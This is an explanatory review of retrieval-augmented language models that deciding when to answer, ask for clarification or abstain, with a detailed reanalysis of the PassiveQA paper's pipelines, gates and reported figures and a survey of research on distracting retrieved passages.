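# Inference-time gates, training and epistemic passivity in retrieval-augmented language models

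## Retrieval, gates and the decision not to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by fetching related documents and giving them to a language model along with the question. A language model is a program that writes text using numerical parameters, often billions, which its developers fit to a large body of text during training. The parameters normally stay fixed afterwards, so the model has no record of later events or of a company's private files. Retrieval supplies this material when a question is asked. Customer-support assistants and legal research tools commonly use RAG.

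When the retrieved documents do not settle the question, the system should ask the user for a missing detail or say that it cannot answer. Many RAG systems answer anyway. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) argues that better retrieval can make this problem worse, that a checking step in front of the model helps only a little, and that a model has to learn in training when not to answer.

### How a RAG system produces an answer

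Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages called chunks, usually a few hundred tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). For *DeclineCraft*, a test built on the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) cut 2,642 pages into 11,612 chunks of about 1,500 characters each. Cutting loses information. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a chunk from a financial filing which says that the company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter. A reader who sees only that chunk can't tell which company or quarter it refers to.

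An embedding model then converts each chunk into a list of numbers (384 in Baidya's system), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it too and looks for the chunks with the closest lists. OpenAI's retrieval guide illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The best match, a sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969, shares no words with the question but scores 65% for similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words but scores 28%.

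Embedding search, which matches text by meaning, can miss exact strings. For the query "Error code TS-999", it may return passages about error codes in general. Many systems therefore run a keyword search as well. The usual formula, BM25, scores a chunk on the words it shares with the question, giving more credit for rare words and limiting the credit for repetition. The system merges the two ranked lists, and another model, called a reranker, scores the top chunks against the question and keeps the best. Anthropic reranked 150 chunks and kept 20, while Baidya reranked 20 and kept five. The system adds the selected chunks to the language model's prompt, and the model writes its answer.

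Engineers judge a retriever mainly by whether it returns the relevant passage. Anthropic cut the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 chunks from 5.7% to 1.9% by combining keyword search, reranking and a short note of context attached to each chunk. In *DeclineCraft*, the five retrieved chunks included the target passage for 91.0% of the questions that the wiki could answer. Neither figure covers questions whose answers are not in the collection. For those questions, a search for the five closest chunks still returns five chunks. OpenAI's file-search tool, which gives the model up to 20 chunks, has a default relevance threshold of zero.

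Newer systems follow a less rigid sequence. *SoK*, an overview of the field (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes "agentic" RAG, in which the model controls when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Each round then raises the same problem of determining whether the material retrieved so far is enough.

### Answer, ask or abstain

Baidya opens with a user who asks a legal assistant, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system retrieves the correct clause and replies that yes, employees are entitled to it after two years of continuous service. The user has been employed for fourteen months. The reply states the rule accurately but misleads this user, because the system never established how long they had worked. Better retrieval would not have helped, since no statute contains the user's start date.

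Baidya distinguishes three actions by what is missing:

- **Answer** when nothing that the question depends on is missing and the retrieved evidence leads all the way to a conclusion.
- **Ask** when the user could supply the missing detail, as with the length of service.
- **Abstain** when no reply from the user would close the gap.

*DeclineCraft* includes a good example of a question that calls for abstention: how many armor points does copper horse armor provide? The wiki documented this item only after the test's documents had been collected, and the retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and would provide 0 points, when the true figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues count that denial as a failure because the item's absence from the documents does not show that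 it is missing from the game.

Baidya also offers a measure of incompleteness for a question *q*:

I(q) = missing items / (known items + missing items)

If the redundancy question involves two known facts and one missing fact, I(q) is 1/3. This ratio is a rough guide at best, because one missing fact out of ten can make a question as unanswerable as five out of ten. It also does not show whether the model should ask the user or abstain, which depends on whether the user has the missing fact. Baidya hypothesises that the risk of a wrong answer rises with I(q), but reports no statistical test of this.

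Baidya says that ordinary RAG systems lack "epistemic passivity", a term the paper uses repeatedly but never formally defines. A working definition that fits the usage is the disposition to ask or abstain rather than answer when the available information does not settle the question. Baidya writes at one point that the model has "no finetuned disposition toward epistemic passivity", but the working definition leaves open which part of a system produces the disposition. If passivity were defined as something that training installs, the thesis that it requires training would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

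In most earlier work, the system can only answer or abstain, with no option to ask a question. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer and includes ambiguous questions among the cases that call for it. Baidya would have the system ask about many of those. The survey also covers refusals of harmful requests, which are separate from the problem of missing information.

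Greater general ability does not seem to make models better at abstaining. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that model size had almost no effect on abstention, and that the leading models did only slightly better than much smaller ones. Those models are now old, but newer results agree. Across the 27 models in *DeclineCraft*, Thakur and colleagues found no significant association between correct abstention and release date, nor between correct abstention and size among the 20 models whose size they knew. The larger models did answer more accurately.

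### Where a developer can intervene

A developer who wants a system to withhold answers more often can modify the retriever, a gate, or the model's parameters. Changing the retriever changes what the model reads.

A gate decides, while the system is in use, whether the user gets the model's answer, without changing the answering model's parameters. It can act before the model writes anything, by inspecting the question and the retrieved chunks, or after the model has finished an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, study gates that act afterwards. These score the model's confidence in its answer and withhold the answer if the score falls below a threshold. A gate is hand-set if a person chose its rules and thresholds, and learned if developers fitted its decision rule to labelled examples, for instance by training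 a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. Because a learned gate also involves training, the contrast between gates and training is only about whether the answering model itself is trained.

The remaining option is to change the answering model's parameters. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, and include questions paired with the reply "I don't know". They can also reward the model during training for abstaining instead of answering wrongly. Zhang and colleagues stress that an operator can move a gate's threshold at any time, whereas a model trained to abstain has a more or less fixed rate of answering.

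The dispute over *PassiveQA* is about gates that decide whether to answer, but in this literature "gate" can also mean a component that decides whether to retrieve. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, have the model draft 20 tokens without any documents, compute its uncertainty, and run a search only if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. With one model on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the gated system searched for 33.8% of the questions and got 62.2% right, against 57.6% when it always searched and 60.8% when it never did. The gate saves time and keeps out some unhelpful passages, but the system answers every question whether or not it searches, so it cannot abstain.

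### Measuring the decision

In an invented example, a test has 100 questions, and the documents contain enough information to answer 60 of them. Without a gate, a model answers all 100. It gets 48 of the 60 right and 12 wrong, and it should have asked or abstained on the other 40. Two alternative gates for this model each withhold half of its answers, one at random and the other selectively.

| | No gate | Random gate | Selective gate |
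|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Settled, answered correctly | 48 | 24 | 42 |
| Settled, answered wrongly | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Settled, answer withheld | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Not settled, answered | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Not settled, answer withheld | 0 | 20 | 35 |
| **Coverage** | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| **False-answer rate** | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| **Error among answers** | 52% | 52% | 16% |
| **Over-refusals** | 0 | 24 | 6 |

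Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Baidya also uses "coverage" for the share of a question's words that appear in the retrieved text, which is better called term overlap. The false-answer rate is the share of all test questions that the system answered when it should have asked or abstained. It excludes wrong answers to questions that the documents settled.

Error among answers, also called selective risk, is the share of the system's answers that were wrong or that it should not have given. For the selective gate, that is 3 + 5 = 8 out of 50, or 16%.

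Over-refusal means abstaining from a question that the model would have answered correctly. The selective gate withheld 15 answers to settled questions, but 9 of those answers were wrong, so only 6 were over-refusals. Wen and colleagues describe a looser measure that counts every abstention from an answerable question, which here would be 15 out of 60, or 25%. The stricter measure requires an evaluator to know what the model would have answered.

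The random gate halves the false-answer rate only because the system answers fewer questions. The error rate among the answers it gives stays at 52%. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the hallucination rate, which they define as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly.

The error rate among answered questions can also mislead if it is reported without coverage, the share of questions answered. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions, with 99% of those answers correct, to one that answers 80%, with 90% correct. The first model makes fewer errors per answer, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. A fair comparison therefore measures both models' error rates at the same coverage.

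### Three claims

Baidya's argument contains three claims, and each could hold without the others.

The claim is that improving retrieval can raise the number of false answers. The proposed mechanism is that a stronger search finds passages that look more like support, and the model answers from them even when they are insufficient. Retrieval itself is not necessarily harmful. In *DeclineCraft*, models responded that they lacked the answer to an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval, and 56.4% after one search. When the models could request further searches, the figure fell to 46.4%.

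Baidya claims that gates reach a limit because the model's original training makes it too prone to answer. On this view, the right balance of answering, asking and abstaining "cannot be achieved at inference time", meaning while the system is in use. Experiments with a few gates can support the weaker claim that the gates Baidya built stopped helping at some point, but the stronger claim needs an argument that covers every possible gate. Baidya's reason does not obviously provide one, since a gate can discard an answer however prone the model was to write it.

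The last claim is that training can achieve more than a gate can. Testing this requires comparing a trained model with a good gate on the same underlying model, at equal coverage, because training, like a gate, can make a system answer fewer questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain when its documents are insufficient. It abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Training can also improve the answers themselves, so a trained model may make fewer errors at the same coverage without being any better at choosing which questions to decline.

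## PassiveQA's three pipelines: better retrieval, then a gate

Baidya's evidence on retrieval and gates comes from three RAG systems that all run Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI with about 7 billion parameters. The baseline pipeline is an ordinary RAG system. The enhanced pipeline searches more thoroughly, and the gated pipeline adds hand-set rules that can stop an answer before the model writes it. Baidya left the model's parameters unchanged in all three.

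### Four datasets, relabelled

Baidya took questions from four published datasets and translated their labels into the three actions:

| Dataset | Answer | Ask | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShARC (government rules) | Yes, No | Follow-up question | Irrelevant |
| QuAC (conversations about Wikipedia) | Other answered questions | Answered questions marked "follow up" | No answer |
| HotpotQA (facts from several Wikipedia articles) | All questions | None | None |
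| ContractNLI (non-disclosure agreements) | Entailment, Contradiction | None | Not mentioned |

ShARC fits the three actions best. Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, built it from 948 snippets of rules on matters such as grants, benefits and traffic law. For each snippet, annotators wrote a question that nobody could answer without knowing more about the user. In one, a user who works for an employer in Canada asks whether to carry on paying UK National Insurance. The rule covers only the first 52 weeks abroad, so the right reply is to ask whether the user has been there longer. Three annotators judging the same case agreed 72.3% of the time on whether to answer yes, answer no or ask a further question.

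ShARC's Abstain labels are less reliable. Saeidi and colleagues created "irrelevant" cases by pairing a snippet with a question that an annotator had written for a different document. In their task, the model sees only that snippet, which doesn't answer the question. Baidya's systems search one index of chunks from all four datasets. If that index includes the document the question was written for, a system can find it and answer correctly, but the test will count the answer as wrong.

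The same problem is worse in ContractNLI. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." Annotators recorded whether the agreement supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, so a "not mentioned" label applies only to that agreement. According to Baidya, 85.8% of the contracts do not mention reverse engineering, which means about 60 of the 423 training contracts do. The question does not say which contract it concerns, so a search of the common index can return clauses from any of those 60. Baidya describes no filter that would limit the search to the right contract.

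The Ask labels from QuAC are the most doubtful. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) paired crowd workers as student and teacher. The student asked about a section of a Wikipedia article without seeing it, and the teacher replied with an excerpt. The teacher also marked whether the student should, might or should not follow up. Baidya converts "should follow up" to Ask. But the teacher gave this signal along with an answer, as encouragement, and it does not mean that the student left out a detail. In one of Baidya's examples from QuAC, the question "How did the album sell?" is labeled Ask, and the model reply asks the user to specify the album's sales performance, which is what the user wanted to know.

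Many of the Ask labels are of this kind. Baidya drew a more balanced pool of about 61,000 questions from the four datasets, and roughly 17,600 of them are labeled Ask. At most 6,804 of these can come from ShARC, whose training set has 21,890 items, of which 13,830 became Answer and 1,256 became Abstain. HotpotQA and ContractNLI supply none, so at least 10,800, or over 60%, must come from QuAC. Baidya does not say how many of the test questions come from each dataset, but if the mix is similar, many of the "false" answers in the test are replies to questions that a human teacher had answered from the text.

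According to Baidya, the test set has 900 questions, 300 for each action. A system that answered every question would choose the right action 33.3% of the time and have a false-answer rate of 66.7%.

### Three systems on one model

The baseline cuts long contracts and Wikipedia passages into overlapping chunks and leaves the short ShARC and HotpotQA texts whole. It searches by meaning only, and gives Mistral the results along with any earlier conversation. A standing instruction tells the model to answer, ask or abstain, which makes the baseline a little more cautious by design than a RAG system whose prompt mentions only answering.

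The enhanced pipeline makes five changes. It indexes single sentences as well as chunks. It adds BM25 keyword search and gives it the same weight as the search by meaning. Before the search, Mistral rewrites questions that depend on earlier conversation and splits those that seem to need several documents into two or three smaller ones. The pipeline then reranks the results and keeps only the sentences in the top five that share words with the question. Finally, the pipeline prompts Mistral again to check its choice of action, a step Baidya calls self-reflection and reports changed the decision in 12.7% of cases.

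The gated pipeline splits up the work that the other two pipelines handle with a single prompt. It keeps the hybrid search, scores the retrieved passages and applies rules to the scores to select an action. Mistral then gets one of three prompts. The prompt for asking includes the gate's reason and requires a single clarifying question, while the prompt for abstaining requires a specific statement of what is missing.

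### Six rules in a fixed order

The gate uses four scores and what Baidya calls an answerability classifier. Confidence is the reranker's highest score for any retrieved passage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Term overlap is the share of the question's words, excluding common ones such as "how", that appear in those passages. Ambiguity combines five rough signs that a question is unclear. Conflict is the average difference in meaning between the top four passages, as measured by their embeddings. The classifier is a short call to a language model that checks only whether the passages are sufficient, and returns "answerable", "needs clarification" or "not answerable".

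The gate applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If conflict is above 0.70, ask.
2. If confidence is below 0.35 and term overlap is below 0.30, abstain.
3. If ambiguity is above 0.45, ask.
4. If the classifier returns "not answerable", abstain.
5. If the classifier returns "needs clarification", ask.
6. Otherwise, answer.

The reranker's documentation, Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, lists scores for two sentences retrieved for the question "How many people live in Berlin?" A sentence that states the city's population scores 0.9998, and one that says Berlin is well known for its museums scores 0.013. If the index holds nothing on the population and the search returns the museum sentence and four similar ones, the system should abstain.

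The passages are all about Berlin, so conflict stays below 0.70 and the first rule does not apply. The second rule requires confidence below 0.35 and low term overlap. Confidence is only 0.013, but overlap is too high. Without common words such as "how" and "many", the question has three terms, "people", "live" and "Berlin". The museum sentence contains one of them, so overlap is 0.33 and the gate does not abstain. (If the list of common words omits "many", overlap is 0.25 and the gate abstains.) If any other passage mentions people, overlap rises to 0.67. The question is clear, so the ambiguity rule is unlikely to apply either. The decision then depends entirely on the classifier, another language model reading the same passages. If it returns "answerable", the system answers.

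The gate therefore answers by default. In Baidya's formal statement, it abstains by default. It answers only if confidence is high and the incompleteness measure I(q) is close to zero, and asks if I(q) or ambiguity is too high. Under that formula, a confidence of 0.013 would have ruled out an answer about Berlin. Baidya lists I(q) as directly implemented in the gate, but none of the six rules uses it.

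The redundancy question from Baidya's introduction would also pass the early rules. The retrieved clause is the correct one, so confidence is high, and the clause contains the words "redundancy" and "pay". Neither of these two scores reflects the missing length of service, so only the ambiguity score or the classifier could catch it.

The conflict rule has a different fault, because it measures how different the passages are, and passages can differ without contradicting each other. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026), a paper on searching for contradictions, notes that earlier work had argued that cosine similarity, the measure behind this score, cannot express contradiction. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), which used one embedding model, a long sentence about funding had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two extra words and 0.98 to a version with a negation.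 Baidya's gate uses another embedding model, but with scores like these, two passages that contradict each other would have a conflict of 0.02. A conflict above 0.70 suggests that the passages are about different things. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from articles on different subjects, so this rule could make the system ask about questions it has the evidence to answer.

Better retrieval can also make the gate less likely to abstain, because the rule requires both confidence and term overlap to be low. A reranker that finds a closer passage raises the highest score, which is used as the confidence. Keyword search raises term overlap by favouring passages that share words with the question. Both increases are likely even when no passage contains the answer. The Berlin scores show that a reranker can give a related but useless passage a very low score, but the gate may still not abstain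 if term overlap is too high.

### The published results

Baidya reports six figures for each pipeline:

| Pipeline | Coverage | False-answer rate ("hallucination rate") | Ask recall | Abstain recall | Decision accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 67.3% | 42.7% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 34.0% | 26.7% |
| Enhanced | 78.7% | 51.7% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 34.0% | 26.7% |
| Gated | 54.0% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 38.0% | 35.3% |

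Decision accuracy is the share of questions for which the system chose the labelled action. Ask recall is the share of questions labelled Ask for which the system asked, and abstain recall is the same measure for questions labelled Abstain. Precision is the share of a system's uses of an action that were correct. An F1 score combines precision and recall for one action, and macro F1 is the average of the three actions' F1 scores.

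Baidya bases the claim about better retrieval on a rise in the false-answer rate from 42.7% to 51.7%. The gate then lowered the rate to 33.8%. Given the remaining errors, Baidya calls the gated pipeline's results "a clear upper bound" on what a system can achieve without changing the model.

Accuracy was poor throughout. The baseline and the enhanced pipeline scored 34.0%, barely above the 33.3% a system would get by always answering.

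Baidya's description of the baseline also disagrees with the table. Baidya writes that the baseline answered 80 of 100 questions labelled Abstain and 75 of 100 labelled Ask, with a recall of 12% for Ask and 9% for Abstain, but the table lists those recalls under the enhanced pipeline. Baidya also writes that the five changes left the pattern of decisions exactly as it was, but in the table Ask recall rose by ten percentage points and Abstain recall fell by 17.

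### Recovering the counts

Baidya reports only a few of the question counts, so the counts below are probable values reconstructed from the published percentages.

Those few counts are out of 100 questions per action for the baseline and 150 per action for the gated pipeline, so the tests probably had 300 and 450 questions, although the paper gives 900. With 300 questions, the baseline's false-answer rate of 42.7% can only mean 128 false answers, and its coverage of 67.3% can only mean 202 answers. Its accuracy of 34.0% means 102 correct decisions. Two of these were requests for a detail and 26 were abstentions, which leaves 74 questions that the baseline was right to answer. Adding the 128 false answers gives 202, which matches the coverage figure.

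The same check works for the enhanced pipeline, where 81 + 155 = 236, and for the gated pipeline with 450 questions, where 91 + 152 = 243. The agreement also confirms that Baidya's "hallucination rate" is the false-answer rate.

| Reconstructed counts | Baseline | Enhanced | Gated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions | 300 | 300 | 450 |
| Answered, label Answer | 74 of 100 (74%) | 81 of 100 (81%) | 91 of 150 (61%) |
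| Answered, label Ask or Abstain | 128 of 200 (64%) | 155 of 200 (77.5%) | 152 of 300 (51%) |
| All answers | 202 | 236 | 243 |
| **Error among answers** | 63.4% | 65.7% | 62.6% |
| 95% interval | 57–70% | 59–71% | 56–68% |

The percentages would also fit 900 questions per pipeline, with every count two or three times as large. The error rates would then be the same, and only the intervals would be narrower.

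### Answering more, answering less

A system that chose at random which questions to answer would have a 66.7% error rate among its answers, because two thirds of the test questions call for an action other than answering. The three pipelines had error rates of 63.4%, 65.7% and 62.6%. These figures are minimums because they don't count wrong answers to questions that the system was right to answer.

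The false-answer rate changed much more than the error among answers because the pipelines answered different numbers of questions. The enhanced pipeline gave 34 more answers than the baseline, and 27 more false ones. About 22 of those 27 came from answering more often, since 34 extra answers at the baseline's 63.4% error would include about 22 false ones.

The fall in the false-answer rate with the gate also comes mostly from lower coverage. Randomly discarding the enhanced pipeline's answers until coverage dropped from 78.7% to 54% would have lowered the rate from 51.7% to 35.5%. The gated pipeline reached 33.8%, less than two points lower.

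Comparing how often a system answers each group of questions shows its judgement more directly. The baseline answered 74% of the questions it should have answered and 64% of the others, a gap of ten percentage points. The enhanced pipeline answered 81% and 77.5%, a gap of 3.5 points. The gated pipeline answered 61% and 51%, also a ten-point gap, so it was no better at telling the two groups apart than the baseline, the simplest system in the study.

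Baidya gives no error bars, and with so few questions they are wide. For a single percentage from a small test, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, which the table above uses for the error among answers. All three intervals include 66.7%. For the difference between two percentages p₁ and p₂, from separate groups of n₁ and n₂ questions, the standard 95% margin is

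1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This gives gaps of 10 ± 10.9 points for the baseline, 3.5 ± 9.6 for the enhanced pipeline and 10 ± 9.6 for the gated one. The gated pipeline's gap is only just distinguishable from zero. The apparent drop in judgement between the baseline and the enhanced pipeline has a margin of more than 14 points, so it may be due to chance. The rises in the false-answer rate (9.0 ± 8.0 points) and coverage (11.3 ± 7.0 points) are less likely to be due to chance.

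Even these margins are probably too small. In simulated tests of 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard 95% interval for a single percentage contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They also warn about tests with several questions on the same text, because a model that struggles with the text will tend to fail on all of them. QuAC has about seven questions per conversation and ContractNLI has 17 per contract. If the test really had 900 questions for each pipeline, the baseline's margin would shrink to about six points and the gated pipeline's to about seven. Both would then clearly have some ability to pick the right questions, but the gate would still not have improved on the baseline's.

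### What the gate did improve

The gate's gain was in ask recall, which rose to 40% (60 of 150 questions), from 2% in the baseline and 12% in the enhanced pipeline.

Some of this came from choosing Ask more often for all questions. The macro F1 scores show how much, because they depend on how often a system chose each action. The baseline's score of 26.7% is possible only if the baseline chose Ask seven to nine times in 300 questions, and the gated pipeline's 35.3% only if that pipeline chose it 142 to 147 times in 450. The gated pipeline therefore chose Ask for about 40% of the questions labelled Ask and about 28% of the rest. The margin of error on that 12-point difference is about nine points, so the gate probably had some ability to identify the questions labelled Ask.

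Abstention did not improve. Baidya reports that the gated pipeline answered 87 of the 150 questions labelled Abstain, or 58%, close to its 61% rate on questions labelled Answer. It answered only 43% of those labelled Ask, so the pipeline's ten-point gap comes mainly from the Ask questions. Of the 63 Abstain questions it did not answer, it abstained on 20 and asked the user about 43. The order of the rules may contribute to the low number of abstentions, because the conflict rule sends questions to Ask before the gate can abstain.

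Abstention recall was lower with the gate (13.3%) than in the baseline (26%), probably because the gated pipeline abstained less often. The baseline abstained on about 90 of its 300 questions, or 30%, and the gated pipeline on between 60 and 65 of 450, or about 14%. In both cases, recall was close to the rate at which the system abstained on all questions, so neither system showed any sign of recognising when to abstain.

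The labels make the gain in asking harder to interpret. All the Ask questions come from ShARC and QuAC, while the Answer questions also include long, self-contained ones from HotpotQA and ContractNLI. Choi and colleagues examined 100 QuAC questions and found that 86% depended on context, often because a word such as "he" referred to something outside the question. Baidya says that an unresolved pronoun triggers the ambiguity score. The gate could therefore raise its ask recall by recognising the style of a QuAC question, whether or not the user had left anything out. Results for each dataset would help settle this, but Baidya reports them only for each of the three actions.

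Baidya also does not report how often each rule decided the outcome, or what happens when a rule is removed. The gated pipeline differs from the enhanced one in its scores, rules, classifier and prompts, and any of these could have caused the gain in asking. Baidya reports results for only one threshold setting, which gives a single pair of values for coverage and error, so the results do not show the best this gate could do. Baidya's fine-tuned planner reaches a higher macro F1, 55.6%, but on a different set of test questions.

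### Did better retrieval cause the rise?

Baidya attributes the enhanced pipeline's extra false answers to retrieval that surfaced "more plausible-looking but insufficient evidence", but the experiment does not isolate that cause. Baidya never measured how often either pipeline retrieved the passage with the answer, so the enhanced retrieval may not have been better. It could have been worse on some questions. For instance, keeping only sentences that share words with the question could remove the one that contains an exception to a rule.

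Self-reflection is a particular problem for Baidya's explanation because it does not involve retrieval. It changed the decision on 38 of 300 questions (12.7%), and the enhanced pipeline answered 34 more questions than the baseline. If most of those decisions changed from asking or abstaining to answering, self-reflection could account for nearly the whole increase. Baidya does not say which way the decisions changed, and did not test the five pipeline changes one at a time, which would have shown how many of the extra answers remained without self-reflection.

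The claim that better retrieval increases overconfident answering also has less outside support than Baidya suggests. Baidya cites a survey on hallucination, but in the current version of that survey, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe hybrid search and reranking as ways to reduce hallucination. They write that rerankers filter out irrelevant text that could distract the model.

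The proposed mechanism is still plausible. In *CLADE* (2026), a page with no relevant evidence raised models' abstention by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page, while a page with only partial evidence raised it by 14.7. Baidya would have had to compare how many passages were related to the question but insufficient in the enhanced and baseline pipelines to find the same effect.

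## Why stronger retrievers can return more misleading passages

A passage can match a question well without containing the answer. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks what colour Napoleon's horse was. A passage about the colour of his first wife's horse is close to what the user wants, and a model that reads it may reply with that colour. A related passage that lacks the answer but leads the model to answer anyway is a distracting passage.

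A better retriever removes more plainly off-topic passages. The wrong passages that remain tend to have the right subject and kind of fact but the wrong year, person or version. Baidya's claim about better retrieval depends on models answering from such passages, and other researchers have tested more directly whether models do this.

### The earlier experiments

Cuconasu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. Given only the passage with the answer, the model got 56.4% right. Adding one distracting passage cut this to 45.9% or 42.8%, depending on the order of the two passages. They then tried a retriever trained to reject wrong passages that look right. The wrong passages it still returned did slightly more damage, cutting accuracy to 40.7%.

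The same study became better known for a stranger result, that adding random documents could improve accuracy. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments. Distracting passages again reduced accuracy on the original models, but the benefit from random documents mostly disappeared once they used a clearer prompt and stopped cutting answers off at 15 tokens. These changes also raised Llama 2's accuracy from 60.9% to 81.3% when it was given only the answer passage. They used the better settings only in the random-document experiment, so it is uncertain how much harm distracting passages really caused in the 2024 setup.

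In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave each model one passage with the answer and a growing number of wrong passages. The wrong passages came from the embedding retriever E5, a weaker embedding retriever, BM25 keyword search or random selection. Models made more mistakes with wrong passages from E5, the strongest retriever, than with those from BM25. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones.

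In ordinary retrieval, where the answer may be missing, E5 had a relevant passage among its top 40 for 90% of questions, against 73% for BM25. Even so, as the number of passages grew, accuracy with E5 rose and then levelled off or fell sharply, while accuracy with BM25 generally kept rising or slipped only a little.

### Measuring the distracting effect

These experiments measured lost accuracy, which does not show whether a model would decline to answer when the answer is absent. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured that directly. They give a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer only from the passage or output NO-RESPONSE if the answer is not there. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is

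DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability that the model gives NO-RESPONSE as its reply. In practice they read off the probability of the first token of NO-RESPONSE, so the model does not need to write anything. A score near 0 means that the model would almost certainly abstain, and a score near 1 that it would almost certainly answer.

One test question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005. The retriever returned a passage that gives September 29, 2007, as the Cartoon Network date for a later English version. This passage scored 1.0 on all seven models tested. A passage about talks with Asian broadcasters, which another model wrote for the experiment, scored below 0.15 on all seven.

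The seven open models came from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families and had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The 4,700 questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQA and PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. Amiraz and colleagues searched Wikipedia with E5, with and without a reranker that rescored the top 20 passages. They excluded every passage that contained or implied the answer.

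Higher-ranked irrelevant passages had a larger distracting effect on average, and adding the reranker increased the average effect in the top positions. Amiraz and colleagues attribute this to selection, because an irrelevant passage that scores well with both the retriever and the reranker must look a lot like an answer. The most distracting passages were largely the same across models, so the effect seems to depend more on the passage than on the model. The 3-billion-parameter models were the most easily misled, although one of them, Falcon 3 3B, often failed to abstain as instructed, whatever the passage contained.

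A model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory gets a high score even if the passage did not influence it. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, since memory should affect all of those about equally. They also dropped questions for which the retriever found no relevant passage, so their test includes only questions that Wikipedia can answer.

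In a test of whether the score predicts real errors, models answered questions with a distracting passage next to the correct one. Passages with a score above 0.8 lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by about 6 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, and Qwen 2.5 3B from 80.9% to 69.4%. Passages with a score below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

### When the harm outweighs the benefit

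The reranking result concerns only the irrelevant passages. A reranker also moves relevant passages to the top, which leaves less room for irrelevant ones, so reranking could increase or decrease false answers overall.

Let *r* be the share of questions for which the system finds the right passage, and *d* the chance that the model answers when it does not have that passage. If every answer without the right passage counts as false, then

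false answers = (1 − r)d

Suppose a stronger retriever raises *r*, the share of questions for which it finds the right passage, from 0.6 to 0.7. Its wrong passages are also more convincing, so *d*, the share of the remaining questions that the model answers falsely, rises from 0.5 to 0.6. False answers still fall from 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of all questions to 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Because the share of questions without the right passage shrinks by a quarter, *d* would have to rise by a third, to 0.67, to cancel the benefit.

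This holds only if the collection contains the answers. For a question whose answer is not there, *r* is zero with any retriever, and false answers rise from 50% to 60%. If a share *u* of the questions is of this kind, the total is

false answers = ud + (1 − u)(1 − r)d

| Share of questions with no answer in the collection | Weaker retriever | Stronger retriever |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20% | 18% |
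| One sixth | 25% | 25% |
| Two thirds | 40% | 46% |
| All | 50% | 60% |

With these invented numbers, the stronger retriever leads to more false answers when more than a sixth of the questions have no answer in the collection. In *PassiveQA*, two thirds of the test questions call for asking or abstaining, and the false-answer rate could not have reflected any benefit on the third that call for an answer.

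For questions that the collection can answer, better retrieval helps much more than it harms. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the top five passages included one with a distracting effect above 0.8, and measured how accurately Qwen 2.5 7B answered from five passages in random order. The figures are averages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

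| Retrieval | Questions with a highly distracting passage | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 37.1% | 51.0% |
| Keyword search and reranker | 49.3% | 59.8% |
| Embedding search | 49.8% | 68.4% |
| Embedding search and reranker | 52.7% | 71.0% |

Each improvement in retrieval accuracy also gave the model highly distracting passages on more questions. Yet answer accuracy rose by 20 points from the weakest system to the strongest. A developer whose users ask only questions whose answers are in the documents should choose the strongest system.

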